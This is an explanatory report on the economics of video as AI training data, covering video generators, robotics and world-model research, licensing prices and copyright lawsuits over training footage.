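A developer competing on these features needs more video of particular kinds, and may have to search a very large collection to find it. GF Securities similarly describes obtaining, cleaning and precisely labelling good video as a hidden cost of competing. The stock of suitable footage is therefore much smaller than 10 trillion seconds, though nobody has published an estimate of its size.

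### Matching a rival's features

A developer may invest in a product that loses money if going without it would cost more. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year from chatbot subscriptions. Adding a video generator would cost $500 million a year and bring in $200 million of new revenue, so on its own it would lose $300 million. But if 2% of subscribers would otherwise leave for a rival that offers video, the generator also protects $400 million of revenue, and the company comes out $100 million ahead.

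This gives companies a reason to follow each other. According to 温 and 李, Chinese companies released nearly ten video models in the first eight months of 2026, and Kling's main competitors include ByteDance's Seedance and Alibaba's HappyHorse. Alibaba also bought a small stake in Kling. If every company adds video, though, they all bear the cost and none gains subscribers. Followers may also earn little directly from video. Hailuo, a video generator from the Chinese developer MiniMax, earned $17.5 million in the first nine months of 2025, while Kling was expected to earn $140 million over the full year, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】快手可靈AI月活躍用戶突破1200萬，料去年收入達1.4億美元* (2026).

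Anthropic's results suggest that a developer can do very well without selling image or video generators. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Daily Sabah attributes this growth to an early focus on coding. It lists the company's products as a chatbot, a coding agent and Claude Cowork, an agent for businesses, and includes no image or video generators. Anthropic's revenue in that half-year was about 74 times Kling's, and its operating loss was about 4% of revenue.

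Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which is still very fast. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi blamed the slowdown on several unpopular models, the data-retention rules for one of them, and a strong new model from OpenAI. None of these reasons is related to generating images or video.

Anthropic's Claude can read images and use a computer by looking at screenshots, so it has matched its rivals in the abilities that office work requires. Anthropic also sells mainly to businesses, which choose a model for particular tasks. A chatbot for the general public may lose more customers if it can't make a birthday card or a short clip, so Anthropic's success is weak evidence about that market.

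Competition also limits how much data a developer needs. To avoid losing customers, its model only has to be about as good as its rivals' models, and it can stop expanding its dataset when they do. It may not need to train a model at all. Some of Kling's largest overseas customers provide AI models and infrastructure, and they offer video by paying to use Kling's model. A developer that mainly wants to add a missing feature can do the same.

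### Owning both the videos and the product

A laboratory without a video platform benefits from another hour of footage only if the added revenue exceeds the cost of licensing or downloading, storing, processing and training on it. Google already stores YouTube's videos, so it avoids several of these costs and has reason to keep adding footage for longer. YouTube receives more video in ten days than Emu3.5's entire video collection contains.

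A platform also records which videos people finish and which they skip, which helps with filtering, although popular footage isn't always good training data. Its engineers already know how to handle video at this scale, which the LAION-BVD team found harder than locating the videos. Kuaishou attributes Kling partly to its own expertise in processing video data.

A platform can earn money from a video model without selling access to it, because advertisers can use the model to make more advertisements and creators can use it to make more videos for the app. Kuaishou's advertising revenue in the second quarter rose by about RMB0.8 billion from a year earlier, almost as much as Kling's revenue for the quarter. Kuaishou linked the increase to tools that generate marketing material. It is hard to tell how much those tools contributed, since advertising revenue fell by 11% in the third quarter,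 when competition increased and online sellers cut their spending.

ByteDance appears to rely more on this internal use. An investor told 温 and 李 that Seedance is closely tied to Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app in China, and that ByteDance's own products get priority for Seedance's limited capacity. Kling depends less on Kuaishou's app, with nearly 80% of its first-quarter revenue coming from overseas.

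Owning a platform has not made Kling profitable, however. Kuaishou's app has more than 400 million daily users and a vast supply of their videos, but the company still expects spending on Kling to reduce its profits in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to RTTNews' *Kuaishou Technology Slips To Loss In Q3* (2026). Even with cheap footage, Kuaishou has to pay for computing, which takes up much of its additional investment. A laboratory without a platform that sold the same product at the same price would have to pay for footage as well.

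## Why do robotics and world-model researchers want more video?

Researchers have few recordings of robots at work, while ordinary video shows people handling objects in far more places than any robot has worked. A model trained on a lot of video can learn to control a robot arm from as little as 62 hours of robot recordings. But the most helpful footage for robots is first-person video with the hand movements recorded. Developers may have to film it specially, so robotics demand for video could grow a lot without using up the video already online.

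### Why robots are short of data

Open X-Embodiment, a collection of 49 public robot datasets, holds 1.3 million recordings but only about 1,900 hours, according to *OpenWAM* (2026), which describes an open robot model. AgiBot World, another large dataset, holds about 3,000 hours. Even after adding video of people and simulated robots, the OpenWAM team had about 14,600 hours, as much video as YouTube receives every half hour.

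Somebody usually has to steer a robot by remote control to make these recordings, and every hour ties up an expensive machine. Filming people is much cheaper, but ordinary video lacks a record of the actions. A clip of a hand lifting a cup, for example, contains no commands that a robot's motors could follow.

### From watching to acting

Researchers get around this with a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, often in response to actions. The usual method has three steps:

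1. The model trains on ordinary video by predicting future or hidden parts of each clip.
2. It trains on a smaller set of recordings that include the actions, and learns which action causes which change.
3. Developers use the model to plan, by comparing the predicted results of different actions, or to train a policy, which is a model that turns what a robot sees directly into an action.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta followed these steps. The team trained an encoder with about 1 billion parameters on 22 million videos and images, including more than a million hours of video. The software hid some patches of each clip, and the model predicted a numerical description of them instead of their pixels. A description can record that a ball is moving left and leave out the exact position of every blade of grass behind it, which no model could predict.

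For the second step, they trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. Each frame came with seven numbers, three for the arm's position, three for its orientation and one for its gripper. An action was the change in these numbers from one frame to the next.

To give the robot a task, the researchers showed it a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. The planner then searched for the actions *a* that made this distance as small as possible:

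distance = ‖P(a, s, z) − z_goal‖

Here z describes what the camera sees now, s is the state of the arm, and P is the predicted description after the actions. The robot carried out the first action, took a new picture and planned again. The team tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations:

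| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

In the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers helped the robot by also giving it two pictures of intermediate stages, so it didn't have to work out the order of the steps. They tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked.

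The results give only modest support for collecting much more general video. Increasing the dataset from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 point. For a model trained on YouTube footage alone, choosing more relevant scenes raised the same average by 1.4 points. Assran's team also adapted an early version of NVIDIA's Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of footage. In one laboratory, Cosmos took four minutes to plan each action and failed every pick-and-place trial. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. Twenty times more video evidently didn't make up for a less suitable method. However, nobody had reported using Cosmos this way before, and its developers might have got better results.

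### Learning to navigate from general video

Tong and colleagues tested how much a model needs video of the task itself. They used navigation examples to train a model to predict what a robot's camera would see after a movement, given four frames from the camera and the movement written as ordinary text. To plan a route, they used the model to compare 120 possible eight-step sequences of movements and picked the one that should end nearest the goal.

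A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion tokens of general data planned better routes than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. Video without text helped most, but captioned images and even ordinary text helped too. Another experiment kept the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data. Raising that share above 1%, or 2 billion tokens, did not noticeably improve performance.

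The model had presumably already learned from the general video how a view changes when a camera moves, so it needed few examples to connect those changes with commands. This is the clearest case for general video in robotics, but navigation is a favourable task because online video is full of moving cameras and a navigating robot doesn't have to touch anything. The experiment also doesn't show how long adding more general video would keep helping.

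### Practising in a simulated world

Planning every movement is slow, so some researchers train a policy inside the world model instead. The policy tries an action, the world model predicts the result, and training rewards the actions that lead towards the goal. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using only recordings and practice in its own simulation. Simulated practice would be especially useful for robots, which can break things when they practise in the real world.

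Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds that a user or an AI agent can move through. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024) reports that when DeepMind released Genie 2 in December 2024, it said a lack of rich and varied training environments had held back such agents. Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and produced 24 frames a second in real time (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025). Genie 4, unveiled in October 2026, adds sound and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3 (The Indian Express, *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*).

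*Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, in The Free Press Journal, reports an experiment in which a Gemini model broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them. Waymo, the driverless-car company, has used Genie 3 to build a driving simulator. But two minutes is short for training, and details can still drift in longer scenes. DeepMind described Genie 2's training data only as "a large-scale video dataset", which doesn't help us estimate how much these models would improve with more footage.

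NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a model that handles text, images, video, sound and actions together. The model represents the movements of cameras, cars, human hands and robots in a common form, so it can train on both first-person video of people and recordings of robots. After further training on robot data, the smaller version scored 39.7 on a test of robot control, compared with 28.1 for π0.5, a specialised robot model. NVIDIA calls the shortage of training data and environments "a persistent bottleneck" and uses Cosmos 3 to generate artificial training video. If that works well, world models could reduce the amount of real footage developers need.

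### Does more first-person video make better robots?

Egocentric video, filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing a task, has produced the strongest results so far. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 20,854 hours of it. Software estimated wrist and finger positions in each frame, and the models learned to predict how the hands would move. The team then trained each model on 20 to 100 robot demonstrations per task and tested it on five difficult tasks, such as unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe.

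The average task score, which gives credit for partial completion, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. The error in predicting human hand movements followed a simple formula:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

L is the loss and D is the amount of video in thousands of hours. (The paper gives D in hours, but that would make the loss negative.) Each doubling of the video lowers the loss by about 0.002, so each improvement of that size needs twice as much footage as the one before. The formula gives a loss of zero at about 3 million hours, so it must stop holding before then.

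The task score rose by about 0.09 with each doubling. At that rate it would reach its maximum of 1 after three more doublings, at around 160,000 hours. Even this optimistic projection for these five tasks requires less than 0.01% of the estimated 10 trillion seconds of online video, though harder tasks would leave more room for improvement.

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains in a stricter comparison. It kept the robot data and the amount of training fixed and varied only the human video, from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. With the full amount, success on simulated household tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for a model built on a vision-language model, and from 39.6% to 45.4% for one built on a video generator. These gains amount to 13 and 14 extra successes in 240 trials, so chance could explain a good part of them.

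The amount of robot data probably explains much of the difference. Yuan's models were trained on about 350 hours of robot recordings alongside the human video, while Zheng's models were given no robot data until their final training, which used a small number of demonstrations. Human video is probably most useful to a developer with few robot recordings. The two teams also used different tasks and scores, and Zheng's team had over ten times as much human video.

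In Yuan's experiments, adding more human video reduced errors in predicting wrist position by 10% to 20%, but didn't consistently reduce errors in wrist rotation or finger position. Human fingers differ from robot fingers, and software often misjudges where human fingers are. A robot may therefore learn from this footage how to reach for an object long before it learns delicate finger work.

Variety seems to matter as much as quantity. When Yuan's team took all the human video from a single dataset, errors in wrist position were 2.8 to 5.7 times as high as with a similar amount from several sources. This may also explain why human video can work better than the same amount of robot data. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), robots succeeded 85.3% of the time when training began with human video and 61.3% when it began with an equal amount of robot data. Success was 60.0% with half of the human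 video and 52.0% with none. *HumanScale* (2026) also found that carefully selected human video could be better than the same amount of robot data, and that prediction errors kept falling as the data grew from 100 to 5,000 hours.

*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) cites a robot model called Dyna-2, whose developer extended training to a million hours of human video and reported that the model kept improving at robot tasks.

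### Can text teach physical understanding?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known critic of relying on text. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs, and regards large language models as a dead end. IO+'s *Europe's $1B AI bet* (2026) reports his view that they "can't truly reason or plan, because they lack a model of the world". AMI's models, like V-JEPA 2, predict compressed descriptions.

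Others have moved in the same direction. Computer scientist Louis Castricato began to feel he was reaching a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

The argument combines two claims. The first is that text leaves out physical information, which is plainly true of the finger movements a robot has to learn. The second is that a model without this information can't reason or plan. Language-first models are strong evidence against the second claim, because they write software and carry out long office tasks. In the Tencent group's padding experiment, models that had never been given a picture got much better at written problems about space as they were scaled up.

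Robotics researchers also rely on language-first models. Zheng's models and one of Yuan's two designs started from models already trained on text and images, and Genie 4 uses Gemini to plan a scene and check its frames. In NVIDIA's own tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly outscored the larger Cosmos 3 model on reasoning about robotics, 58.2 to 57.8, but Cosmos 3 led by far on driving, 79.3 to 47.2. Gemini's robotics score suggests that developers can add physical knowledge to a language model without abandoning the language-first approach, but it doesn't show that text is enough, because Gemini can also interpret images and video.

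LeCun co-authored both V-JEPA 2 and the study by Tong and colleagues, and at least two other researchers from those projects now have senior jobs at AMI. Much of the best evidence for learning from video therefore comes from people whose careers depend on its success. The robot trials are still real results, but independent replications would be especially valuable.

### Do video generators learn physics or only appearance?

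A video generator can produce a convincing fall without having learned how gravity works. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PhysResponse* by giving ten generators scenes with specified gravity, friction and speed. They then ran each scene in a physics simulator with different settings until the simulated motion matched the generated video. The best-matching settings showed how strong gravity was in the generated scene.

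When the team asked one of the better models, MiniMax-H3, for the Moon's gravity, about 1.6 metres per second squared, the objects it generated moved as if gravity were 11.8, stronger than on Earth. Across the ten models, the correlation between requested and measured gravity was between −0.13 and +0.16, compared with +0.77 for correct simulations. Common measures of visual quality did not detect the problem. On three of them, a video that repeated the first frame scored better than every model.

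This may be too harsh a test of what the models learned from video, because they were trained on very little footage from the Moon. A model could have learned how objects fall on Earth without learning what motion a number like 1.6 stands for. But *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found serious errors under ordinary conditions too. The study gave eight models 40 simple experiments and measured the results in 1,280 videos. For a dropped object, it checked whether the distance the object fell grew with the square of the time. All the videos of falling objects looked consistent from frame to frame, yet the average score was 26.6 out of 100.

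The best model overall, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.8, and Cosmos 3 scored 42.5. All eight models did very well at showing water settle to the same level in connected containers. The models seem better at showing how a scene should end up than at getting the motion right, as one would expect if they had learned more about appearance than dynamics.

Exact scores and rankings deserve some caution. On pairs of videos of the same task, Gao's automatic scoring matched human judgements 52% of the time, while people agreed with each other 57% of the time. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrected problems affecting 57.6% of the samples in an older physics benchmark, and the ranking of the models changed substantially. But these measurement problems can't easily explain why eight models did so badly at something as basic as falling.

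More general video might reduce these errors, but targeted data may do it faster. Li's team trained one generator further on simulated videos with known physical settings, drawn from a set of 72,000. On types of interaction new to the model, its gravity error fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, still far above the 3.6% that the same method measured for correct videos. Developers can produce more simulations like these without collecting footage.

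A world model can also be useful before its physics is accurate, as Cosmos 3's robot-control score shows. A robot that takes a new picture after every action can correct small mistakes. Inaccurate physics is a greater risk when a policy trains for a long time inside the simulation, because the policy may learn tricks that don't work in the real world.

### Which footage robots need

General online video contains little of the footage robots need most. Assran's team labelled only 168 of the more than one million hours in V-JEPA 2's collection as egocentric (first-person). A robot also benefits from video of a task filmed by cameras placed like its own, with the hand or motor movements recorded at the same time.

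Zheng's team made a small dataset of this kind, with about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings. People performed 344 tabletop tasks wearing motion-capture gloves and wrist trackers, with one camera on the head and one on each wrist, and a robot with the same camera arrangement performed the same tasks. After training on both this dataset and the large egocentric collection, a robot could fold a shirt with 88% success from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Models trained on only one of the two datasets failed. When the team left finger movements out of the large-scale training, the robot performed poorly on every task.

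Usable footage is also much scarcer than raw footage. Yuan's team started with about 18,000 hours of egocentric video and kept about 1,850, because they needed complete actions and reliable tracking of the hands and camera. They had recorded nearly half of those hours themselves.

A developer could film far more. About 500 people wearing cameras for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would record a million hours in a year. If only a tenth of the footage were usable, as in Yuan's study, recording a million usable hours would take 5,000 people. How much developers film will depend partly on the price of each usable hour. A million hours would be 0.04% of the video estimated to be online, so robotics companies could greatly expand collection and still use almost none of the existing video.

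Training on robot recordings could still take a lot of computing power. *RoboHarness* (2026) cites LingBot-VA, a robot model trained on about 16,000 hours of recordings, which processed 1.4 trillion tokens. That is about 24,000 tokens for each second of footage, including any repeated passes, compared with about 280 for Emu3.5. Robot control depends on small, quick movements, so a developer can't keep just one frame every four seconds, as the Emu3.5 team did.

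### Who is paying for it

Most of the disclosed money comes from investors and large technology companies, not from sales of world models. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, and investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In June, Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD joined a €267 million funding round for Odyssey, another world-model company, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). AMD has since bought World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for $8.2 billion. OpenAI has turned from Sora to world simulation.

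Nvidia, AMD and Amazon sell chips or computing services that world models need, so they could profit from this research even if the start-ups' own products sell slowly. Carmakers can use simulation more directly. Rivian bought a company called Third Dimension to test its self-driving software, according to The Indian Express. Google plans to offer Genie 4 to its AI Ultra subscribers, which will bring in some revenue, though that revenue will be hard to separate from the rest of the subscription.

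AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has said that the company is starting with fundamental research and that people shouldn't expect a product in three months or revenue in six. He also predicted that "in six months, every company will call itself a world model to raise funding."

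## What does the data cost, and who can refuse to supply it?

AI developers have recently paid between about $10 and $240 for an hour of video. At those prices, a robotics company can afford all the footage current experiments use, but a developer trying to make up for a text shortage would probably have to spend billions of dollars. Scraping video from the web costs much less but carries legal risk. Lawsuits over images, music and video have so far increased that risk and caused delays, but they have rarely stopped anyone from training.

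### Four ways to get the data

A developer can scrape images and video from the web, license them from their owners, pay people to record new ones, or use what people upload to a platform it owns. In every case it has to store, decode and filter the material, and perhaps caption it.

Most of this processing is cheap compared with a licence. An hour of high-definition video takes up about 1 gigabyte, so storing it for a year costs 24 cents if storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month. At Emu3.5's rate of 280 tokens a second, the hour becomes about a million tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so a model with DeepSeek V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters needs about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train on those tokens once. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 12 minutes, which costs about 41 cents at a rental price of $2 an hour.

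On these assumptions, storing a collection as large as Emu3.5's 6.9 million hours for a year and training on it once would cost about $4.5 million. Licensing the same collection at $10 an hour would cost $69 million.

Captioning is also fairly cheap if software does it. A 10-billion-parameter captioning model could process the same million tokens for about 3 cents, though decoding the video and writing the captions would add to that. Human labour costs far more. A reviewer who earns $10 an hour and watches at normal speed costs as much as the cheapest licensed footage. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Rick Zhuang considers human review essential when hands move subtly or objects are partly hidden.

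### What sellers charge

In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and several other companies were paying hundreds of online creators $1 to $4 a minute for unpublished video, The Japan Times reported. Most footage sold for $1 to $2 a minute, but buyers paid more for 4K video, drone footage and 3D animation. They valued unpublished video because rivals couldn't have scraped it from the internet.

News archives may be cheaper. Streaming Media's *Litigating and Monetising Content Licensing to LLMs* reports that a consultant was advising television stations to ask for $20 to $30 an hour of footage. The suggested licence lasts one year, lets the station withdraw, and forbids imitations of particular people or their voices. At that rate, a developer that used the same archive for a new model every year would pay $100 to $150 an hour over five years.

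Media and the Machine's *The 12 Oddly Specific Things Big AI Is Paying For* put the going rate for footage of household chores at roughly $10 to $40 an hour in 2026. One AI company wanted 200,000 hours, which would cost $2 million to $8 million at that rate. Other requests were much narrower, such as 10,000 clips of white balloons at weddings.

Wages account for most of the price of chore videos. Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, reports pay of $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region. The founder of Objectways, a company that collects such videos, found that only about half of the submitted footage was usable. Wages therefore come to $10 to $40 per usable hour, as much as the reported selling price. To make a profit, a seller has to hire mainly in countries with lower wages, reject less footage or sell the same recordings several times.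 One founder closed his data start-up, Eidon AI, because of logistics, advance payments and low margins, according to Inc. Russia.

Pay depends on the place and the equipment:

- Workers in Los Angeles could earn $80 for two hours of footage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026).
- OpenTrain AI's *Household Video Data Collector for Personal Robotics* (2026), a job advertisement, offered Americans $30 an hour, rising to $60, to do chores with a wearable gripper.
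- An October advertisement from OpenTrain AI offered $8 to $12 for first-person video of workplaces in countries including Argentina and Brazil. Another offered $140 for each photograph of a person with their twin.
- Human Archive, a start-up that collects recordings in more than 30 countries, pays as little as $1 an hour, Inc. Russia reports.

Prices could fall as supply grows. Memories.ai, a start-up that pays people to film their work, told Shao that its network recorded more than 1 million hours in its first month of testing. At $10 an hour, that would have cost $10 million, most of the $16 million the company has raised from investors. It probably paid less than $10 an hour on average, unless customers covered much of the cost. It hopes to have more than 10 million hours by March 2027.

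Some footage is free. Reka, an AI company, paid contractors to record first-person video and has released it under a licence that lets other companies train on it and sell the results.

### The price of a token

To compare these prices with text, a developer has to decide how many text tokens an hour of video is worth. At Epoch AI's rate of 22 text-token equivalents a second, an hour is worth about 79,000. At Chameleon's rate of 1,024 tokens a frame and one frame a second, it is about 3.7 million. If only the spoken words are useful, an hour of constant speech is worth about 9,000. The cost per million tokens is then:

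| Price per hour | Speech only | 22 tokens a second | 1,024 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1,100 | $126 | $2.70 |
| $40 | $4,400 | $505 | $11 |
| $60 | $6,700 | $760 | $16 |
| $240 | $27,000 | $3,030 | $65 |

A developer that wanted to add the equivalent of DeepSeek V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens would need about 417 million hours of recordings if they were encoded at 22 tokens a second. Even at $10 an hour, that would cost $4.2 billion. At 1,024 tokens a second, the developer would need only 9 million hours, which would cost $90 million at the same hourly price.

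The second figure looks affordable, but it relies on a count of encoder output, and sellers have a reason to prefer high counts. Ryan Steelberg, who heads Veritone, a company that arranges such licences, told Streaming Media that a single frame could contain up to 2,000 tokens. Even 22 tokens a second may be too high a count for a developer who wants to replace text.

Licensing all 10 trillion seconds of online video, or 2.8 billion hours, would cost $28 billion at $10 an hour and $167 billion at $60. These totals are the same whichever token rate is right.

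No such purchase is likely, because the footage has millions of owners. The average price might also be well below $10. The reported prices are for unpublished, professional or specially recorded video, and the owner of an ordinary holiday clip might accept a few cents. But finding and paying that owner could easily cost more than the clip. Streaming Media puts the minimum useful purchase at about 100,000 minutes, or 1,700 hours, so nearly everyone who has uploaded a video would need an intermediary to combine their footage with other people's.

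### Which uses can bear these prices

Robotics developers can afford to buy training video at the scale researchers have tested. Zheng and colleagues used 20,854 hours of first-person video, which would cost $0.2 million to $0.8 million at the going rate for video of chores. A million usable hours would cost $10 million to $40 million, or 1% to 4% of what AMI Labs raised in March.

Some data companies expect robots to need far more than that. An executive at Micro1, which collects 160,000 hours a month, told Yang that robots would probably need "billions of hours" in total. According to Inc. Russia, Vineet Velmurugan of Encord, another data company, thinks a household robot will need five times as much video as YouTube holds. Five times the research firm Omdia's estimate of YouTube's size is about 12 billion hours, which would cost $123 billion at $10 an hour. By comparison, investors put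 $33.4 billion into robotics companies in the first half of 2026. Both forecasts come from people who sell data, and nobody yet knows how much a reliable robot requires.

The data needed for basic visual ability is also cheap. Nearly all the gains in Hwang's experiment came from roughly 47,000 hours of footage, which would cost $0.5 million to $2.8 million at $10 to $60 an hour.

A company that makes a video generator can pay for selected footage but probably not for its whole dataset. A million hours at the most common 2025 prices would cost $60 million to $120 million, or 12% to 24% of Kling's annualised revenue in March. Buying speech data is harder to justify at these prices. Even at $10 an hour, the 88 million hours of audio used to train Qwen3.5-Omni would cost $880 million, more than ElevenLabs' annual revenue, although audio alone may sell for less than video.

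The cost is hardest to justify when the data is meant to replace text. A developer would pay at least $126 per million text-token equivalents at Epoch AI's rate, with little evidence that its model would get better at language.

Buyers also risk paying for footage that soon loses its value. A seller told Streaming Media that what developers want changes every three to six months. Puneet Jindal of Labellerr AI, which films factory workers in India, told Yang that demand for first-person recordings might not last if AI can eventually convert ordinary YouTube videos into that viewpoint. A developer unsure of its needs has reason to buy small amounts often, even if one large purchase would cost less per hour of footage.

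### A seller's accounts

CuriosityStream, an American documentary company, has built a business on this demand. CuriosityStream (2026) reported $14.1 million of licensing revenue for the second quarter, 48% more than a year earlier, and rights to over 3 million hours of video and audio. That is about $4.70 of quarterly revenue for each hour in the library, which isn't the price of licensing an hour because the company doesn't license its whole library to every customer and can license the same hour to several.

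The revenue total also includes ordinary licences to broadcasters and sales of computer code. In some periods it includes barter, in which CuriosityStream swaps programmes with another media company and records the estimated value of what it receives as revenue. Barter made up $3.8 million of the company's $6.0 million in licensing revenue in the first quarter, according to Subscription Insider's *CuriosityStream Expects Licensing Revenue to Surpass Subscription Revenue in 2026* (2026).

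CuriosityStream's profits have been slow to turn into cash. It reported net income of $8.9 million in the second quarter, but its operations used $4.2 million more cash than they brought in. At the end of June, customers owed it $6.0 million in licensing fees that were not due for more than a year.

AI developers have since become CuriosityStream's main source of licensing cash. Its licensing revenue was $11.7 million in the third quarter, and the company said in November that nearly all of the cash portion came directly from AI developers. In late 2025 it owned about 300,000 of the 2 million hours it offered and paid half of its AI fees for the rest to the partners that owned them, according to Streaming Media. CuriosityStream reported that higher payments of this kind helped reduce its gross margin from 58.7% to 48.8% in a year.

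Sellers do some of the preparation. CuriosityStream indexes, clips and annotates video and can deliver it at 300 gigabits a second. If each hour of video takes up 1 gigabyte, it could send its whole library in just over a day. But buyers of news archives generally ignore the existing labels and use their own software to identify what is on screen.

By November, CuriosityStream had more than 3.5 million hours of video available for AI training, which it calls one of the largest collections of its kind. That is about 0.13% of the estimated 10 trillion seconds of video online. At 22 tokens a second, it would add less than 1% to DeepSeek V4-Pro's training data. A developer that wants most of the world's video therefore can't get it from professional sellers at any price.

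### Lawsuits over images and films

Copyright owners who refuse to license their work may still be unable to keep it out of training data. In the United States, developers rely on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025* describes two major fair-use decisions and one large settlement that year. Robertson and Whitford (2026), in *Unclear legal landscape for AI spawns licensing*, report that the number of American copyright suits over AI reached 100 in April 2026, with the fair-use question still unsettled. They found that this uncertainty was leading many owners to seek licensing deals.

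Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in Britain over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures, but its witnesses testified that all the training took place on servers outside the country. Copyright applies country by country, so Getty dropped its claim over the training, as Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains. Stability's limited records had made it hard to establish what happened where.

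Getty also argued that Stability infringed copyright by bringing the finished model into Britain. The High Court rejected this in November 2025 because the model's weights never contained or stored copies of the photographs, according to Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Tobitt (2025) reported that a judge later allowed an appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", citing "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Getty took the question to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

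So far, the British case has affected where developers train models more than whether they train them. A successful appeal could matter more, because a developer might then need licences to offer a model in Britain even if it trained the model elsewhere. Getty has a separate case in the United States, where most of Stable Diffusion's training took place.

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing the image generator Midjourney in California. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), a judge approved a procedure in September 2026 that both sides had agreed to. Midjourney must copy all the images and video it used to train versions 4 to 8 into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, who can then look for their clients' films. That makes it riskier for any developer to assume that nobody will find out what it scraped.

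The studios also argue that Midjourney encouraged its users to generate infringing pictures. *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* (Moreno, 2026) reports that Midjourney tried to narrow the suit by citing a Supreme Court ruling from March that limited the liability of internet providers, and that the studios replied that the ruling doesn't protect companies that deliberately promote infringement. In November the judge seemed inclined to let the studios pursue this argument, according to *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* (Clough, 2026). The case has raised Midjourney's legal costs and potential damages, but it has not stopped the company from releasing models.

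Disney is open to deals with other developers. In December 2025 it agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and let people use its characters in Sora, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI has since closed Sora, so the agreement is weak evidence of what a lasting licence would cost.

Two European cases could change developers' copyright risks. Germany's highest civil court is due to rule on 17 December 2026 in a photographer's suit against a non-profit association that built an open dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). A ruling for the photographer would make it riskier to assemble such datasets in Germany, including ones that companies elsewhere might use. In the other case, an adviser to the European Union's top court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers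 Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That case concerns news articles and model output, so it will probably make developers spend more on preventing their models from reproducing copyrighted work.

### Music settlements and YouTube downloads

Music companies have made more progress by negotiating. Universal settled with the song generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio's rival Suno the following month, according to a timeline by Dynamoi. Warner also settled with Udio and planned to launch joint music services with Udio and Suno in 2026, PYMNTS reported. The lawsuits let these labels charge for music they had refused to supply. Universal and Sony continued to sue Suno, and Sony also continued its case against Udio.

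Some of the remaining claims concern how developers obtained the music. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law, forbids bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted work. Sony argues that Udio did this by defeating YouTube's "rolling cipher", a protection against downloading. Udio replies that the cipher doesn't control access, according to McKool Smith, a law firm that follows these cases. McKool Smith also reported that Universal tried to add similar claims against Suno, and that the court in that case agreed to delay the schedule by about three months.

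YouTube creators used the same law to sue Snap in January 2026, after similar suits against ByteDance and Meta, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from January 2026* (2026). Another group of YouTubers and podcasters sued Meta in February, Copyright Alliance reported, and in April creators sued Apple, OpenAI and Amazon.

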